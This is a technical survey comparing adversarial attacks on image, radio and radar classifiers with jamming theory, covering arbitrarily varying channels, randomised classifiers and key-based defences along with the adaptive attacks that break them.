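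The proof holds only if the boundary is quite flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the largest ball that touches the boundary without crossing it. When m is 1% of d, the ball's radius must be at least about 500 times r. They could not measure the radius directly in real networks, but they tested the predicted perturbation length on four combinations of network and image collection, with 1,000 images each. For m down to 1% of d, the average length was within 10% of the prediction. They also restricted the perturbation to faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The network labelled the altered picture a pineapple, although it looked the same as the original.

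The linear explanation is only an approximation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they follow different linear formulas in different regions of input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version usually lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more region boundaries than a path in a random direction. It concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

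That seems right for the strict version, in which one formula covers both the image and its altered copy, but the attack only needs the gradient to remain a useful guide over a short distance. Where it doesn't, the attacker can recompute it along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this by taking many small steps and pulling the perturbation back within the budget after each one. *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports that FGSM succeeded in 5% of attacks on a network that recognised radar signals, while PGD succeeded in 95%.

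The dimension factor also doesn't explain why inputs lie so close to a boundary. It gives the ratio between an informed attack and random noise, but not the size of either. If every input lay very far from the nearest boundary, the attacker would have the same 52 dB advantage and would still fail.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that the data contain patterns that predict the class well but can be reversed by a tiny change. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With the true class y written as +1 or −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each input. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favour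 a cat's ears over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

A simple calculation shows how such features can make a classifier both highly accurate and highly vulnerable. Suppose each of 3,072 pixels averages +0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 1. One pixel alone gives the right answer 52% of the time. The sum of all the pixels is right 99.7% of the time, because the small averages add up while the variation largely cancels. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.1 towards the wrong class reverses the sign of every average, and the sum is then wrong 99.7% of the time. Random shifts of the same size leave the accuracy almost unchanged. The classifier combines weak evidence as a spread-spectrum receiver does to recover a weak bit, but it uses a pattern that anyone can learn.

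To test the idea on real images, Ilyas and colleagues added a small perturbation to each picture in a training set so that a standard network would misclassify it, for example by labelling a dog "cat". They then gave each picture its wrong label, although people still saw the original object. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. When they picked the wrong labels at random, the new network was right 63.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, where guessing would score 10%.

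In a harder version, every class received one fixed wrong label, so all pictures of dogs, for example, were labelled as cats. A network that learned the visible shapes would then classify real dogs as cats. The new network still scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for ordinary pictures.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They also repeated an experiment by Preetum Nakkiran that suggests the theory is incomplete. Nakkiran had built perturbations that fool one network but not others of the same design trained from different random starting points. When Crawford and colleagues trained new networks on such perturbations, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing. These perturbations contain almost nothing that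 is generally true of the classes and seem to exploit quirks of one network. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist, but reply that useful fragile features are enough to keep models vulnerable unless training discourages their use.

Crawford and colleagues call the quirks "adversarial bugs" and estimate how common they are by comparing how four sister networks respond to an image before and after an attack on a fifth. If the four networks' responses barely change, the attack counts as a bug. On CIFAR-10, about 40% of successful attacks were bugs when changes were limited to 3 brightness steps out of 255, but only 0.2% were at 8 steps. Bugs are also easier to disrupt. After small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, about 86% of images with perturbations deliberately built not to transfer returned to the correct label, while 95% of ordinary adversarial images kept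 the wrong label. A defence that removes only the bugs could therefore look good against weak attacks and fail against slightly stronger ones.

Other researchers question whether the fragile features are real properties of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that they became largely useless in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from images without labels. It describes them as shortcuts specific to one way of training. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many fragile features are entangled with meaningful ones, so a perturbation that looks like noise may still be related to recognisable shapes.

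*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) gives a newer explanation, based on how networks represent features internally. Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The features then have to share directions, so activating one slightly activates others. In normal use this interference is small because only a few features are active at once. An attacker can slightly activate many features, each with the sign that pushes the target feature the same way, so that many small effects again add up.

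Gorton and Lewis trained small networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, which is called superposition. As superposition increased, the networks generally became more vulnerable, and training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. In a full-sized image network, they could test only whether this training reduced superposition, which they measured indirectly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reaches a similar result, and states that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but has not been shown to be necessary.

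These accounts are largely compatible. Superposition could be how a network stores the useful but fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found. The relabelling experiment is hard to explain if all adversarial examples are mere quirks, but Nakkiran's experiment shows that some are. The fragile features are the harder problem for a defender. Removing them lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and other networks trained on similar data are likely to rely on them too.

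### Crafted interference against ordinary jamming

Radio classifiers allow a direct comparison between adversarial perturbations and jamming, because both are radio signals with measurable power. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, attacked a network that identifies which of 11 modulation schemes a signal uses. Each input is 128 samples, each a pair of numbers that give the wave's strength and phase (its position within its cycle). For an input of 256 values, the linear account predicts that a perturbation has an advantage of up to 24 dB over noise.

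The researchers measured the perturbation with the L2 norm, because its square is proportional to power. A perturbation budget for a radio signal, unlike one for a photograph, is therefore a jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S). In the white-box attack, a perturbation no stronger than the receiver's background noise made the network misclassify every signal. If the signal is 10 dB above the noise, a perturbation at the noise level has a J/S of −10 dB. A spread-spectrum link may tolerate a J/S well above 0 dB, so the classifier can fail under interference too weak to disturb the link.

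That attack requires the attacker to know the exact signal in advance. Sadeghi and Larsson therefore also built a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on most signals. They computed the gradient directions for a sample of signals and used the direction these had most in common. At a J/S of −10 dB, the universal pattern cut the network's accuracy by half and did far more damage than random noise of equal power. A pattern computed on a different network, without access to the target, worked nearly as well.

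In *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024) varied the attacker's knowledge in smaller steps. They attacked the same modulation classifier and several networks that tell Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals apart. An attacker who knew the network's design but trained a separate copy from a different random start did almost as much damage as one with access to the network itself. The attack weakened as the copy became less similar. Against the modulation classifier, even the least informed attacker did more harm than noise of equal power. Among the Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G networks, the one most accurate on clean signals (97%) was the least accurate under stronger attacks.

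Such classifiers can also form part of an anti-jamming system. Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Deep Learning for Air Transportation Communication Jamming*, studied a network that recognises seven types of jamming so that an aircraft or control tower can choose the right countermeasure. It correctly identified 95% of cases when the jamming was 6 dB above the noise. But adding a learned component to a protected radio gives the enemy something new to attack, because a jammer who adds a suitable perturbation to the jamming signal could make the receiver choose the wrong countermeasure.

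In the radar experiments of Ma and colleagues, the attacker is a radar that alters its signal to mislead an enemy's surveillance receiver. The receiver turns the signal into a picture of frequency against time and classifies the picture. The attacker cannot alter the picture and convert it back into a signal, because the picture leaves out the phase. Ma and colleagues therefore followed the gradient back through the picture to the complex numbers it was computed from, from which they could reconstruct a signal.

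Their two main attack methods succeeded on average in more than 60% of cases against networks they had not been built for. But the experiment had only three types of radar signal. If these were equally common, a network that always gave the same answer would be wrong in 66.7% of cases, and many of the reported rates are at or very near that number. The transferred attacks may have made the networks useless without controlling their answers.

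### Timing and phase over a real channel

An attacker who adds a perturbation to a stored file controls exactly where each value goes, but one who transmits it does not, because the perturbation and the signal it is meant to disturb reach the receiver by different paths. Sadeghi and Larsson found that their universal pattern still worked after a random circular shift, in which the part that leaves one end of the window re-enters at the other. Zhang and colleagues object that this property does not hold when the pattern is out of step by a fraction of a window. However, an attacker who transmits the pattern repeatedly would produce this kind of circular shift in every window. The objection matters more for perturbations built for one particular signal.

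Zhang and colleagues simulated late arrival, gaps in the attacker's transmission and noise on the attacker's path, and report that a low-power attack still significantly reduced accuracy. But their model of the path only adds noise, while a real path also shifts the phase of the perturbation. If the phase shifts by an angle θ, a linear score changes by e|w| × cos θ instead of e|w|. At 90 degrees the effect is zero, and beyond that the perturbation pushes the score the other way. A 2.4 GHz signal has a wavelength of 12.5 cm, so an error of about 3 cm in the path length shifts the phase by 90 degrees. With many classes, a push in the wrong direction may still cause some wrong answer, but the attacker can't control which one. Reflections make the attack harder still, because several copies of the signal arrive with different delays and phases.

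The difficulty largely disappears when the sender adds the perturbation, because the signal and perturbation then leave the same antenna, take the same path and stay aligned. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) describes a sender that alters its own signal to hide the modulation from an eavesdropper's classifier, and tests the method over five kinds of simulated channel, including three with fading. An enemy trying to keep a military receiver from classifying its transmissions has this advantage over a jammer interfering with someone else's signal.

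### Defences for signal classifiers

*Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* describes its method as the first defence for modulation classifiers. The method uses random noise and less confident target labels during training, and lets the system reject a suspicious input instead of labelling it. Zhang and colleagues train several classifiers, each on attacks of a different strength. A separate network estimates the strength of the perturbation in a new signal and passes the signal to the matching classifier. This improved accuracy by 30–50% compared with conventional adversarial training, which trains one classifier on attacked examples.

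Two defences from late 2026 try to remove the perturbation. In *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recover clean signals from noisy ones. Every incoming signal passes through it before classification. The network has a setting for the assumed noise level. Setting it too high damages good signals, and setting it too low leaves part of the perturbation in place. On 24 modulation schemes, accuracy under PGD attacks was at least 21% higher in relative terms than with adversarial training, so a classifier at 50% would rise to about 60%. Accuracy on clean signals was 10% higher. Against stronger attacks of kinds not included in the adversarial training, the relative gain was at least 40%.

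*Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic, 2026) describes a network that divides its internal description of a signal into pieces and replaces each piece with an entry from a fixed list of codewords, usually a close match. A small perturbation should then disappear unless it changes which entry replaces a piece. In one version, a second network rebuilds the signal from the codewords and passes it to an ordinary classifier. In the other, the classifier works on the codewords directly. Both versions made classification of six signal types significantly more robust. The tests cover clean signals that an attacker alters in storage or on the way between parts of a network, where phase and timing don't hinder the attacker.

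Both defences work only if cleaning or rounding removes the perturbation. That is plausible for an attack aimed at the classifier alone, as in Liu, Wang and colleagues' formulation. An adaptive attacker would treat the denoiser and the classifier as one network and look for a perturbation that still fools the classifier after denoising. Rounding to codewords makes this search harder, because a step function has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, but an attacker can replace the steps with a smooth approximation and use its gradient instead.

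## When defence requires a secret: the theory

A spread-spectrum link loses its protection when the jammer learns the spreading code, but a different design might not need a secret. Information theory can settle whether any design works without one, because its results cover every possible code. Its standard model of jamming is the arbitrarily varying channel (AVC), which Blackwell, Breiman and Thomasian introduced in 1960.

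### A channel whose state the jammer controls

At each step the sender sends a symbol x, the jammer chooses a state s, and the receiver gets a symbol y with probability W(y|x, s). Each message is sent as a codeword of n symbols, one per step. The jammer knows the rules for encoding and decoding, but in the basic model it does not know which message the sender has chosen.

In a deterministic code, the sender and receiver use one fixed table of codewords. In a random code, they have many tables and use a shared key, unknown to the jammer, to choose one. The capacity is the highest rate, in message bits per step, at which longer codewords can make the probability of error, averaged over all messages, as small as desired, whatever sequence of states the jammer chooses.

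Sarwate (2008), in *Robust and adaptive communication under uncertain interference*, uses the example of a channel that adds its two inputs. The sender and the jammer each transmit 0 or 1, and the receiver gets the sum. A sum of 0 or 2 reveals the sender's bit, but a sum of 1 does not, because either of them could have sent the 1. Suppose message A has the codeword 0110 and message B has 0011. The jammer picks a message at random and transmits its codeword.

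| | Sender chose A, jammer imitates B | Sender chose B, jammer imitates A |
|---|---|---|
| Jammer transmits | 0011 | 0110 |
| No key: sender transmits | 0110 | 0011 |
| No key: receiver gets | 0121 | 0121 |
| Key 1001: sender transmits | 1111 | 1010 |
| Key 1001: receiver gets | 1122 | 1120 |
| Key 1001: bits recovered | ??10 | ??11 |

Without a key, the receiver gets 0121 in both cases and cannot tell which message is real. It can be right in at most one case of each such pair, so with N messages its average error is at least (N − 1)/(2N). This is 25% for two messages and nearly 50% for many, however long the codewords are. Tossing a coin to decide does not lower this bound, because the receiver's chances of being right in the two cases add up to at most 1.

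With the key 1001, the sender flips the first and fourth bits, and the receiver flips back whichever of them it can read. If the key is random, each transmitted bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so half the time it matches the jammer's bit and gets through. The capacity is therefore half a bit per step. The two short codewords in the table differ in only two places, and for a quarter of all keys the receiver loses both of those bits. If the codewords differed in 20 places, the receiver would lose all 20 bits for about one key in a million.

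### Symmetrizability

Some channels do not let the jammer copy a codeword directly, but it may still be able to produce the same confusion. An AVC is symmetrizable if the jammer has a rule U(s|x), possibly random, that turns each symbol of a codeword into a state so that, for all x, x′ and y:

Σ_s W(y|x, s) U(s|x′) = Σ_s W(y|x′, s) U(s|x)

On the left, the sender transmits x while the jammer imitates x′, and on the right, x and x′ are swapped. *Compound Arbitrarily Varying Channels* (Chaudhuri, Sangwan and colleagues, 2021) describes this as an attack with a spurious message. In the adding channel, U copies the symbol.

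According to *Detecting Symmetrizability in Physical Systems* (Seitz and Nötzel, 2025), no algorithm can decide in every case whether a channel satisfies the condition exactly, although an approximate version can be checked efficiently by linear programming. Seitz and Nötzel also generated 10,000 random channels for each setting, all with four input and four output symbols. Symmetrizable channels began to appear when the jammer had seven states to choose from, and became more common as the number of states rose. A defender who overlooks some of the jammer's options may therefore wrongly conclude that a channel is safe.

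### Ahlswede's dichotomy

*Elimination of Correlation in Random Codes for Arbitrarily Varying Channels* (Ahlswede, 1978) proved that under average error the capacity without shared randomness is either zero or equal to the capacity with it. *A Study on Arbitrarily Varying Channels with Causal Side Information* (Pereg and Steinberg, 2017) summarises later work by Ericson and by Csiszár and Narayan, which established that the capacity without shared randomness is zero exactly when the channel is symmetrizable.

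The proof starts from a random code with an unlimited number of tables, from which n² are drawn at random. For any one sequence of jamming states, the chance that these tables perform badly is roughly e^(−n²) or less. The number of possible sequences grows only exponentially in n, so some collection of n² tables works against all of them. Selecting one of n² tables takes 2 log₂ n bits. For codewords of n = 1,000 symbols, there are a million tables and the key is about 20 bits long.

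If the channel has nonzero capacity without a key, the sender can transmit those 20 bits in a short prefix and then use the table they select. As n grows, the prefix's share of the codeword shrinks toward zero, so the full capacity becomes available. Anyone listening can read the prefix, but the jammer in this model chooses its states without hearing the transmission.

Ahlswede also proved that a sender who picks codewords at random, without sharing that randomness with the receiver, has the same capacity as one who uses a fixed table.

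A shared key doesn't help if the jammer is too powerful. Suppose the receiver gets the transmitted bit x when the jammer chooses s = 0, and the opposite bit when the jammer chooses s = 1. A jammer that chooses s by tossing a fair coin at every step makes the output random regardless of x, so the capacity is zero with or without a key.

### Jammers with limited power

The dichotomy assumes that the jammer can use any sequence of states. Real jammers have limited power, which can leave the capacity without a key between zero and the full value. In the adding channel, suppose at most three quarters of the jammer's symbols can be 1s, while the sender has no such limit. The sender can then use codewords with slightly more 1s than the jammer can send, so the jammer cannot imitate them. Sarwate's formula gives a capacity of about 0.40 bits per step without a key, compared with 0.5 with one.

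For radio signals the threshold is simpler. Sarwate and Gastpar (2012), in *Relaxing the Gaussian AVC*, consider a receiver that gets the sum of the signal, the jamming and ordinary noise. Without a shared key, the capacity is zero once the jammer's power limit equals the sender's, a J/S of 0 dB, because the jammer can then transmit a convincing codeword of its own. With a key, the jammer can do no more harm than random noise of the same power:

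capacity = ½ log₂(1 + S / (J + N))

S, J and N are the powers of the signal, the jamming and the noise. If the jammer is nine times as strong as the signal and the noise is negligible, the capacity is 0.076 bits per transmitted value. Even an ideal code would therefore need about 13 chips per bit. If the jammer is weaker than the sender, the capacity is the same with or without a key, so a secret is essential only when J/S is 0 dB or above.

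Sarwate and Gastpar's key selects one of K rotations of a single set of codewords. The receiver reverses the rotation, which turns the jamming in a direction the jammer could not have predicted. The error is proportional to n/K, where n is the codeword length, so K has to grow faster than n for the error to vanish. The key is log₂ K bits long, so it still grows slowly.

### How short the key can be

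Bhattacharya, Budkuley and Jaggi, in *Shared Randomness in Arbitrarily Varying Channels*, studied a broad class of channels in which shared randomness raises the capacity. They found that about log₂ n shared bits are necessary and sufficient for codewords of n symbols, which is 10 bits for 1,000 symbols and 20 for a million. This holds even if the jammer knows the message and the codeword, provided it does not know the shared bits.

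Such short keys are enough for one codeword in theory, but a jammer that guesses a 10-bit key at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. Reusing a key for many codewords also gives a listening enemy time to work it out, so a real link needs a long supply of key bits or a secure way to generate them.

The sender and receiver do not need identical copies of a secret. In *Message Transmission over Classical Quantum Channels with a Jammer with Side Information*, Boche, Cai and Cai (2019) proved for channels with quantum outputs that two streams of observations, one at each end, allow the same capacity as a perfect shared key if they are correlated, however weakly.

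### A jammer who knows the codeword

A key can lose much of its value if the jammer knows the codeword as the sender transmits it. In the adding channel, a jammer that sees each bit can send the opposite one. The receiver then gets only 1s, so the capacity is zero despite the key. If at most half of the jammer's symbols can be 1s, Sarwate's formula gives about 0.12 bits per step, down from 0.5.

On other channels, the capacity with a key is the same whether or not the jammer sees the codeword. If the jammer may flip at most a tenth of the bits, for example, it is 0.53 bits per step in both cases. Boche and his co-authors had shown earlier that, without a key, the dichotomy can also fail if the jammer knows the codeword.

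The capacity with a key depends on whether the jammer knows the current symbol. Blackwell, Breiman and Thomasian proved that this capacity stays the same even if the jammer sees all earlier inputs and outputs. This result is the theoretical counterpart of the protection that delay gives a spread-spectrum link against a repeater jammer.

### Hopping without a shared secret

Two radios with no prior contact share no secret key, and a jammer can block their attempts to agree on one. In *Jamming-resistant Key Establishment Using Uncoordinated Frequency Hopping*, Strasser, Pöpper and colleagues (2008) proposed that both radios hop between channels at random and independently. The sender splits its message into short fragments and repeats them on changing channels. The receiver picks up a fragment when it happens to be on the same channel. The jammer cannot predict which channel that will be, and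 it lacks the power to block every channel at once.

This method is slow. With 100 channels, the radios are on the same channel about once in 100 hops. If a message has ten fragments, the receiver needs about 2,900 hops on average to collect them all, compared with ten hops for radios that share a code. If the jammer blocks ten of the channels, the average rises to about 3,200. The radios therefore use the method only to agree on a key, and then switch to ordinary hopping.

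A jammer can also insert false fragments. If it inserted one false version of each of ten fragments, the receiver would face 1,024 possible combinations. Strasser and colleagues link the fragments cryptographically so that the receiver can tell which belong together. The receiver may still assemble several complete messages, so it uses the sender's digital signature to find the genuine one.

This is consistent with the theory of symmetrizable channels. Sarwate reviews results on list decoding, in which the receiver may output a short list of candidate messages. When the jammer has no power limit, a receiver without a key can achieve the full capacity of a random code if the list is long enough. Uncoordinated hopping also produces a list, and the receiver uses the signature to pick the sender's message from it. But the receiver needs a genuine copy of the sender's public key, and the jammer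 must be unable to forge signatures. The jammer in an AVC knows the sender's whole encoding procedure, so it could sign its false messages too.

Two radios can also derive a secret key from their surroundings. In *Self-Controlled Jamming Resilient Design Using Physical Layer Secret Keys* (Prakash, Liu and colleagues, 2018), two radios measure the path between them in quick succession. Reflections and fading affect both directions almost equally, while an enemy elsewhere measures something different. The radios turn strong readings into 1s and weak ones into 0s, discard those in between, correct the remaining mismatches and compress the result into a key for direct-sequence spreading. This method requires a friendly radio at each end of the path.

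### Choosing a classifier at random

A classifier can also choose one of several models at random for each input. The attacker knows the models and their probabilities but not which one will be used. The adversarial risk is the attacker's average chance of success when it makes the best allowed change to each input.

Take two models, each chosen half the time. An attacker can fool the first on a fraction r₁ of inputs and the second on a fraction r₂. For a fraction m, it can fool either model, but no single altered input fools both. On those inputs the attacker has to guess which model it faces and succeeds half the time. Adding up the cases gives:

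risk of the random choice = (r₁ + r₂ − m) / 2

This is lower than the risk of the better model only if m is larger than the difference between r₁ and r₂. With risks of 40% and 44%, an m of 10% gives a risk of 37%, but an m of 2% gives 41%, worse than the better model alone. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, derived the general condition for any number of models. They named the key quantity after matching pennies, a game in which each player tries to outguess the other.

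Transfer makes m small. A larger budget probably makes it smaller still, because Crawford and colleagues found that perturbations specific to one network became rare as the budget grew.

It is also easy to overestimate m. If two models have opposite gradients at some input, the average gradient is zero, and an attack that follows it makes no progress, even though a step along either gradient would fool one model. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that standard adaptive attacks fail in this way, and built a stronger attack that considers the models one at a time.

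### When a fixed classifier is just as good

Even if a random choice among models beats every model in the collection, a fixed classifier outside the collection might do better still. For two classes, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that some fixed classifier always does at least as well as the random choice. Let p(x) be the probability that the random choice answers "class 1" for input x. The proof uses a fixed classifier that answers "class 1" whenever p(x) exceeds a threshold t.

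For an input of class 1, let p_min be the lowest value of p that the attacker can reach. The random choice is then right with probability p_min. The fixed classifier withstands every allowed change if t is below p_min, which is true for a fraction p_min of all thresholds between 0 and 1. The same reasoning works for the other class. Averaged over all thresholds, the fixed classifiers therefore have the same risk as the random choice, so at least one of them is as good or better. This holds even if the attacker knows its threshold, so with two classes the defender gains nothing from secrecy. Random choice may still take less computation, since it runs only one model per input, while computing p(x) can require running them all.

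*Randomization Matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that under mild conditions a random choice between classifiers can beat any fixed classifier, even with two classes. But it assumes an attacker that is penalised for altering an input and so changes it no more than necessary. Against a fixed classifier, this attacker moves inputs just across the boundary, where a second classifier with a slightly different boundary can still get them right. An attacker that can change inputs freely within a set limit has no reason to stop so close to the boundary.

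With three or more classes, randomness can help even against such an attacker. Suppose three equally common inputs, A, B and C, belong to different classes and lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1. The attacker can move each input by up to 0.55. The regions within reach of any two inputs overlap, but no point lies in all three regions. A fixed classifier gives only one answer at each point in an overlap, so it can protect at most one of the three inputs, and its risk is at least 67%.

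Suppose there are two classifiers. In the overlaps AB, BC and CA, the first answers A, B and C respectively, and the second answers B, C and A. Both answer correctly elsewhere in the three regions. An attacker who knows which classifier is in use can fool it on every input. But the attacker must move input A into CA to fool the first classifier and into AB to fool the second, and likewise no single move of B or C fools both. If the defender picks one of the two at random and the attacker cannot tell which, the risk is therefore 50%, lower than any fixed classifier can achieve.

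The advantage depends on the three regions having no point in common. If they shared one, the probabilities of the three answers there could not add up to more than 1, and the risk would again be at least 67%. Under an L∞ budget the regions are boxes, and three boxes that each overlap the other two always share a point, so randomness would help only in a more complicated arrangement, such as a ring of five. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) identifies structural conditions that the data must meet for randomness to help.

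In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) proved that if both sides can randomise, the defender can guarantee almost the same risk whichever side commits to its strategy first. Blackwell, Breiman and Thomasian had also analysed jamming as a game in which both sides may randomise, but the two games differ in what the defender can randomise.

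### Randomness at one end only

In a radio link, the key changes both the codewords and how the receiver reads them. If only the receiver had the key 1001 in the adding channel, the sender would transmit the ordinary codewords and the receiver would get 0121 in both cases, so no secret at the receiver could tell the two cases apart.

A camera's classifier is in the same position. A stop sign does not change its appearance to match a key inside the car, so the defender can randomise only how the classifier interprets the image. If an attacker can make two scenes of different classes produce the same image, the classifier's chances of getting each one right add up to at most 1. In the triangle, a random choice spreads the unavoidable errors better than a fixed classifier can, but it does not remove them, whereas a shared key can in radio.

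Most adversarial images are not that ambiguous, since people still recognise the original object. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that pictures of different classes in several standard collections lie much farther apart than twice the usual perturbation budget. The altered versions of pictures from different classes therefore do not overlap, and a fixed classifier could in principle label all of these pictures correctly under attack. Training has not produced such a classifier, so choosing at random among imperfect models can still reduce the risk if they fail on different altered inputs. However, an attacker who finds a change that fools all of the models does not need to know which one the defender chose.

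## Secret keys, random transformations and randomised smoothing

A car's classifier can hide part of its processing or vary it at random, even though it cannot share a code with the stop sign it photographs. Some researchers scramble every image with a secret key before it reaches the network. Others apply a new random transformation to each image, or use randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of the image with different random noise added and takes the most common answer. Secret keys and random transformations did well in early tests but much worse once attackers adapted. Randomised smoothing needs no stored secret and has a proven guarantee, but the guarantee covers only very small changes to the image.

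### Keys fixed at training

Cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs's principle, under which everything about a system may be public except the key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) applies this principle to image classifiers. The key selects one rearrangement of the pixels. The defender applies it to every training image, trains an ordinary network on the scrambled images, and scrambles each new image the same way before classifying it. The attacker knows the network's design and training data and can see its answers, but doesn't have the key or the values inside the network. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has about 10¹⁹³⁰ possible rearrangements, so guessing the key is hopeless.

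On handwritten digits, an attack that searches for the smallest effective perturbation raised an ordinary network's error rate from 1% to 100%. The keyed network's error rose from 3% to between 9% and 15%, depending on the norm. On small pictures of clothing, its error rose from 11.5% to at most 13.5%. But the attacks were apparently built against the ordinary network. If so, the experiment shows that they transfer poorly to a scrambled network, but gives little evidence about an attacker who plans for the scrambling.

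A linear classifier would gain nothing from this key. Training on scrambled pixels would give it the same weights in scrambled order, so its score for any picture and the best perturbation would not change. The key matters for image networks because most of them combine neighbouring pixels. Scrambling separates those pixels, so the network has to learn a different and usually worse function. On CIFAR-10, scrambling raised the error rate on unperturbed pictures from 21% to 47%.

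Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification*, tried to recover the lost accuracy. Adding the outputs of 25 networks, each with its own key, lowered the error only to 39%. They then turned to the discrete cosine transform, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. They used each key to flip the signs of some of the finer patterns, left the coarse ones unchanged, and converted the result back into a picture. With 15 such networks, the error was 19% on unaltered pictures and 21–23% under attack.

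A direct-sequence receiver also multiplies its input by a secret pattern of +1s and −1s, but the sender has already multiplied the data by the same pattern, so the receiver restores the data and scrambles only the jamming. A keyed classifier multiplies both the picture and the perturbation just once. Flipping signs or moving pixels doesn't change the length of either, so their ratio stays the same and the processing gain is 0 dB. Any protection has to come from the attacker not knowing the gradient, and transfer attacks can often make up for much of that.

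One of the 2019 experiments suggests that the secret contributed little. Taran and colleagues replaced the secret sign flips with zeros in fixed parts of the transform, which discards some fine detail and requires no key. With three networks, the error under attack was 23–27%, compared with 22–26% for the sign flips.

### Scrambling within blocks

The group of Hitoshi Kiya at Tokyo Metropolitan University found a way to scramble images with less loss of accuracy. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, divided each image into small square blocks, left the blocks in place, and applied the same keyed change inside every block. They tried three changes:

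- Pixel shuffling rearranges the colour values within a block.
- Bit flipping inverts half of the values, so that bright becomes dark.
- FFX encryption replaces half of the values using a cipher that turns numbers into other numbers.

With images encrypted in blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, the keyed network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.3% on clean images and 91.5% under a PGD attack with a budget of 8 brightness steps. A fast form of adversarial training scored 83.8% on clean images and 46.4% under attack. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the keyed network scored 72.2% on clean images and 71.4% under attack. An undefended network scored 73.7% on clean images.

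AprilPyone and Kiya gave the attacker the trained weights and the algorithm but assumed that the attacker never sees the model's output under the correct key, so even their black-box attacks used a wrong key. In their adaptive attacks, the attacker guessed a key, averaged gradients over 30 guessed keys, or trained a substitute model with the attacker's own key.

A large number of possible keys does not make such a defence strong. In a 4 × 4 block there are about 3 × 10¹³ ways to choose which half of the 48 colour values to invert, and PGD with a wrong key succeeded on 4.6% of images. In a 16 × 16 block there are about 10²³⁰ ways, but the attack succeeded on 99%. The attacker doesn't have to find the right key if the same perturbations work against models trained with different keys.

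A key can also protect the output. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network*, gave each class a secret binary code and trained a network to produce the code instead of the class name. The system rejects any input whose output matches none of the codes. On handwritten digits, it rejected or correctly classified 94–99% of adversarial images, all built against the original network, which did not use codes. If a perturbation made the keyed network process a 3 as it would a 7, the network would produce the valid code for 7 and the system would accept the image.

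### Attacks that do not need the key

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, broke the pixel-shuffling defence without recovering its key. Their attacker has the trained weights, as AprilPyone and Kiya allow, and proceeds as follows:

1. Remove the secret scrambling step and put a small trainable network in its place.
2. Keep the weights of the defended classifier fixed, and train only the new part until the combination labels ordinary training images correctly.
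3. Compute gradients through the whole combination and use them to build adversarial examples.
4. Submit those examples to the real system, which scrambles them with the real key.

They call this a parametric bypass approximation. It works because the classifier's weights reflect the scrambling, so an attacker can learn a usable replacement for it from them. The attack cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 97% on clean images to 0% under both an L∞ budget of 8 steps and an L2 budget of 0.5. Under the L2 budget, the other attacks they tried without the key left accuracy at 69%.

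Taran and colleagues had considered a bypass of this kind in 2018 and argued that an attacker who cannot see the system's internal values could not train one. The attack does not directly refute them, because they assumed an attacker who knows the network's design but not its weights. But a defender who relies on that difference has to keep the whole model secret, which is much more to hide than a key.

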